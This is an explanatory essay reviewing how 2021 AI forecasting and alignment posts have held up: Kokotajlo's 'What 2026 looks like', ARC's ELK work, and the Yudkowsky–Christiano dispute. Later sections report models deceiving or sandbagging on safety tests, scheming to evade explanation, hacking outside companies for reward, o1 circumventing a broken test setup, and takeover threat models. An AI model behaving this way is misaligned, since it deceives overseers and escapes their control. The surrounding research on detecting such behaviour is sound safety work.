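- OmegaStar, a game-playing network as large as a human brain, which learns from 30,000 video games and the text of the internet
- Amp(GPT-7), a giant language model organized into teams of copies that divide up tasks, with an evolutionary search for the best teams
- Crystal Nights, a simulation in which intelligent creatures evolve
- Skunkworks, which tests and improves engineering designs in very detailed simulations
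- Neuromorph, which starts from a rough scan of a brain and adjusts a simulation until it behaves intelligently

Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance that AI in this world would cause a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His figure would have been 99 percent if he had made no allowance for other people's opinions or unknown problems.

The question isolated a disagreement with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, one of the ELK report's authors. Cotra had estimated how much computing power it would take to train such an AI with existing ideas, and had put about half of the probability below 10³⁵ operations. If a reader puts 80 percent there instead and keeps the shape of the estimate below that point, every probability in that range grows by a factor of 1.6, so roughly the old 31st percentile becomes the new median. By Kokotajlo's calculation, this moves the median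 date for such AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

In a review, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, distinguished the post's question from its examples. Forecasters usually imagine an AI and ask how much computing power it would need. According to nostalgebraist, they should also start with an amount of computing power and ask what people could build with it, since there may be an easier or better way to use the same resources. This idea had influenced nostalgebraist's view of Cotra's forecast.

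The examples were much less convincing to nostalgebraist because they describe what goes into a project and leave readers to assume an impressive result. Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to the claim that more computing power would help engineering simulations. Amp(GPT-7) evolves 50,000 teams over 50,000 generations, but the post doesn't show what this would achieve. Researchers could already have run a smaller version, with 1,600 teams and 1,600 generations, on GPT-3's budget. Without knowing what the smaller search would produce, readers cannot judge whether the larger one would be enough.

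Kokotajlo accepted that the post could have argued more for its designs. The main reason it didn't was lack of time and space, but Kokotajlo was also reluctant to publish persuasive plans for AGI. Kokotajlo thought the post's main contribution was to draw attention to the biggest disagreement with Cotra, more than the change of question that nostalgebraist had praised. The review was still useful to Arnold, who paid $200 for it and wrote in *The 2021 Review Phase* that its explanation had finally made the post's underlying point clear.

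Some of the most specific criticism came earlier, in the original comments. Shah pointed out that the same approach should work on the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A search over 100 generations of 100 simulated worms would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations and cost around $3, yet Shah had not heard of anyone producing a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah noted that even a hundredfold increase would raise the cost only to $300. Kokotajlo admitted not knowing the worm research well enough to settle the question, and Shah did not think reading it was worth the time.

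### How much critical analysis the posts received

Arnold had hoped that all of the top 10 to 20 posts would receive "a significant critical analysis". Of the three posts here, only Kokotajlo's had a review that examined the argument in detail. Akash's criticism of the ELK report was substantial, but mostly about presentation and research strategy.

The prizes for reviews give a rough idea of how reviews were spread across posts. An incomplete list by Arnold names 31 paid reviews, worth $3,325 of the $4,425 eventually paid. Only eight of these reviews concern posts that finished in the top twenty, and they cover six posts. Prizes missing from the list may have gone to other reviews of top-twenty posts, and a review that won no prize can also be critical. Still, when Arnold published the largest batch of prizes, Arnold again asked for detailed reviews of the higher-ranked posts.

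Nine of the 31 paid reviews were self-reviews, including Kokotajlo's of "What 2026 looks like". Authors have an interest in defending what they wrote, but they also know what they have tried since and where it went wrong. One author graded the conclusions and predictions in their own post on the AI system EfficientZero. Logan Strohl reported that part of the original framing of "Catching the Spark" was perhaps half wrong, which an outside reader might not have discovered.

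Payment does not seem to have discouraged criticism, since nostalgebraist and Akash received two of the three largest prizes on the list, at $200 each. The prizes went to reviews that Arnold personally found informative, so a careful check that confirmed what Arnold already believed might have earned less than a new idea, even though it would have been useful to voters.

The larger weakness is that reviewers chose themselves, and some were close to the posts they reviewed. Akash had taken part in the ELK contest, and the dialogue's reviewer had helped edit that post. People close to a post can describe effects that nobody else saw, but they are also more likely to have benefited from it. Someone who spent two months on ELK, got nowhere and left the field would have had little reason to write a review a year later.

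## How the leading AI posts have fared since

The reviewers of winter 2022–23 had little evidence about whether the AI posts were right. Nearly four years later there is much more, especially about Kokotajlo's story of the years 2022 to 2026.

### A story written one year at a time

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo described what he thought most plausible for 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, and described 2023 on that basis. He continued in the same way through 2026.

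Each year therefore has to follow from the one before, which exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a list of separate forecasts. But errors carry over into later years, and a long story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained 35 independent statements, each 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 2.5 percent. Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

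Kokotajlo reviewed the post himself for the 2021 Review, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. He still thought it was great, though he had become a little less worried about AI propaganda and wasn't sure why. He explained that the story stopped where it did because AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027, and he had found that part difficult and confusing to write. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to be decades away had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading.

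### Grading the first three years

For *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user picked out every meaningful prediction about 2022 to 2024. A prediction scored 2 if it was right, 1 if it was ambiguous or nearly right, and 0 if it was wrong.

| Year | Statements | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
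| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The bottom row corrects an addition error in the post, which gives 8 and 6 instead of 9 and 7. The post also gives a mean of 1.43, slightly higher than its counts imply. With either set of figures, accuracy fell with each year, as expected if errors carry over.

The grader also rated how hard each prediction was, from 1 for common knowledge to 5 for something no trend pointed to. All the wrong statements rated at least 3, so Kokotajlo was wrong only where he went beyond what experts already agreed on. The grader's impression was that the technical claims were more accurate than the social ones, and that the story underestimated what AI would be able to do.

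These scores are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Eli Lifland suggested several changes but did not check every score, and he was on the team that wrote *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's later scenario. Another grader could easily have reached different results. For example, the grader listed the story's prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among its three most impressive. Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and counted the same prediction as a miss because companies had trained some bigger models that year.

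### What Kokotajlo got right and wrong

The story's best predictions concern how people would use language models. In it, models write notes to themselves as they work, in a "stream of consciousness" that developers now call chain of thought. Developers also arrange models in "bureaucracies", in which one model calls on others and checks their work, much like today's agent frameworks. By 2025 in the story, developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

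Kokotajlo was wrong about how agents would develop. In the story, researchers combine language models with game-playing AI, and a system that masters Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, leads to useful assistants a year later. In reality, companies trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research. He had overlooked how expensive it is for a model to process the images in a video game, and how little extra revenue a game-playing assistant would bring in.

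Meta's program Cicero reached a high level at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than in the story. But it is hard to count the milestone as simply early, because Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing against an AI, and Kokotajlo recalled that its developers expected people to exploit it if they found out.

Two other misses concern the chip supply and the internet. In the story, new factories ease the chip shortage in 2024, but the real shortage got worse. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* reports that none of seven chip factories that opened between 2022 and 2024 could make the most advanced chips. In the story, AI propaganda and censorship also divide the internet into four territories, two in the West, one under the Chinese Communist Party and one under Putin. Kokotajlo accepts that he was probably wrong about this, but he is unsure how large the real effect has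 been because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

Scott Alexander was more generous in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). He wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", then listed exceptions, including US restrictions on chip exports to China, which Kokotajlo had predicted for 2024 but which came in 2022. Alexander was helping Kokotajlo write *AI 2027* at the time, so he had an interest in Kokotajlo's record.

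The hardest prediction to grade concerns what chatbots say about themselves. In the story, companies try to stop them from claiming feelings, users find the result boring, and the chatbots end up talking about their pains and desires after a short disclaimer. In October 2023, Kokotajlo reversed this forecast in a comment because he expected a few large companies to resist the pressure from users. By the 2026 interview, he considered the original partly right. The flat denials had not lasted, and companies were trying different personalities, but he thought he had probably given market forces too much weight.

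### The story's final year

The story's section on 2026 can now be compared with almost all of that year. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through the economy and society, citing the story's predictions about chatbot user numbers and economic growth. Collier noted that the chip shortage had intensified, especially for high-bandwidth memory.

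| In the story's 2026 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI assistants do serious economic work | Right |
| The assistants come from game-playing AI and play video games with users | Wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Too low: more than a billion people use AI |
| AI has not accelerated economic growth | Possibly too cautious, in Kokotajlo's view |
| There is a new chip shortage | Right, especially for memory |
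| Most people keep to one of a few ideological internets | Wrong |

This is a good record for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT, but other people also foresaw some of what happened. Kokotajlo later recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him in 2021 that the post seemed about right. One commenter, who spent half an hour on their own list of predictions, expected AI to pass the multistate bar exam in 2023, which it did.

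The record is also weaker evidence about the takeover in the unpublished chapter. Up to 2026, the story follows language models through a few changes in how people train and use them. *AI 2027* adds several more, including AI that speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that each further speculation makes a story less likely.

### ELK after the contest

ARC received 197 proposals for its ELK contest in early 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, well below the $50,000 maximum, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an essay encouraging people to enter, the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. The number of prizes is therefore a poor measure of progress on the problem.

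Other researchers, including some at EleutherAI, an open research group, tested whether they could read a model's knowledge from its internal states. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in a prompt. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those in its training data.

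Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested more realistic cases in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on responses in which the model Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defense.

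These experiments show that a model's activations can contain the truth even when its answer is false. They don't test the hardest case in the ELK report, where the AI knows about tampering that no person could detect. The experimenters knew the right answers throughout, so a probe that had learned what a well-informed person would believe could score as well as one that had learned what the model knows. The harder questions come closest to the tampering case, and the probe lost some accuracy on them.

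### ARC's search for explanations

ARC took a more theoretical route. If researchers could explain why the predicted video normally shows a diamond, they might detect when it shows one for a different reason, such as a hacked camera. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was mostly "on the back burner".

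ARC now works mainly on the more basic task of predicting how often a network will behave in a given way, without relying on samples of its behavior. Developers usually test a model on many inputs and assume it will behave similarly on the rest. This fails if the model behaves well only when tested, or if the dangerous behavior is too rare to appear in the tests.

The ARC researcher illustrates the alternative with an example. Every whole number up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, is given +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The problem is to find the average of these values. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers are similar.

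A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument about how the function works. If +1 and −1 should be equally common, and the value for one number reveals nothing about another, then the 1,000 results don't help predict the values for unchecked numbers. The estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The argument could be wrong, but ARC conjectures that whenever such an argument fails, some structure explains the failure, and an estimator can use that structure to correct the estimate.

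So far the method works for simple networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. For wide networks, the algorithm is more accurate than sampling. ARC compares this result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, which deals with training, to be much harder. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve these algorithms, again asking outsiders for ideas but on a much narrower problem.

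The new approach gives up part of what made ELK intuitive. In the original report, a reporter would answer an owner's questions in human terms. ARC's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that the explanations ARC now wants may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm, rather than a person, would use them. ARC would still need a definition of good behavior to train toward, and the researcher admits that ARC has spent very little time on this recently.

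*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a further objection. An explanation of limited size has to leave something out, and it might omit an AI's scheming (its plans to behave well only until it can get away with something else), because scheming would not help to explain why the model does well in training. Someone at ARC later replied that ARC has much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions in 2026 than it had a year earlier.

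Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he assesses two assumptions behind its work. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. The worst-case problem in the ELK report, which he co-wrote, is therefore still open.

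### The dispute over alignment

Yudkowsky and Christiano continued the argument of the MIRI conversations in two posts that came first and third in the Review of posts from 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting disaster. One, which bears directly on Ngo's hope for a task that would be both decisive and safe, was that nobody knew of a pivotal act that an AI could perform while it was still too weak to be dangerous. He also argued that alignment must work on the first critical try, because a failure with a powerful enough system would leave nobody to try again.

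Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He argued that aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually, for example by doing alignment research or demonstrating the risks of unaligned systems. He also thought researchers could learn a great deal from weaker systems before the critical try.

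They have since had many weaker systems to learn from, and Christiano finds much of the evidence discouraging. In *Returning to ARC* he writes that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent". Developers penalize bad behavior in training, but a model may respond by trying harder to avoid the penalty while still pursuing reward. Christiano thinks the last few years have made this outcome look more likely. He sees no conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government, except that the second would need to be more capable.

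Even so, he sees only a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. One commenter found this far too optimistic. They could name no current technique with a good chance of working on much stronger systems, and pointed out that developers had taken weeks to notice their models hacking outside companies. Christiano answered that his figure was not an estimate of overall safety. He thinks it fairly likely that AI will take over even though existing methods could in principle have worked, because developers apply them badly.

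Yudkowsky has become no more hopeful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They cite a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a server to get a secret, but a mistake by the testers had kept the server from starting. The model found a way to start it and made it output the secret directly. They say this shows that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also teaches it to get around obstacles in ways nobody intended, much as Yudkowsky had argued to Ngo in 2021.

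The same systems also provide some support for Ngo's suggestion that an AI could be very capable without large-scale motivations. Christiano describes current models as obsessively focused on their immediate task, and says they would try to take over only if that helped with it. Ngo's hope of handing alignment research to such an AI is more doubtful. Christiano expects AI to speed up this work, but fears that its strategic and conceptual research may remain "slop", good enough to look successful in the short term.

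Christiano also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in 2026. In the announcement he called alignment "a difficult technical problem", whereas Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build such systems now.

### The limits of hindsight

Grading *What 2026 looks like* required judgment, but graders could compare its predictions about 2024 with what happened that year. The ELK report made few such predictions. Its value depends largely on the work that followed, some of which might have happened without it, since Christiano was already working on the problem and other researchers had their own reasons to look for deception inside models. Results from ARC's new approach may soon make the report's value clearer. Christiano expects that if the approach fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

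Yudkowsky's central claim is about an AI powerful enough to take over, so experiments on weaker systems can't settle it. If developers build such an AI and nothing terrible happens, that would count heavily against him. A takeover would not settle his whole disagreement with Christiano, since either the limits of existing methods or developers' careless use of them could have caused it. If governments stop developers from building such an AI, as Yudkowsky wants, the claim may never be tested.
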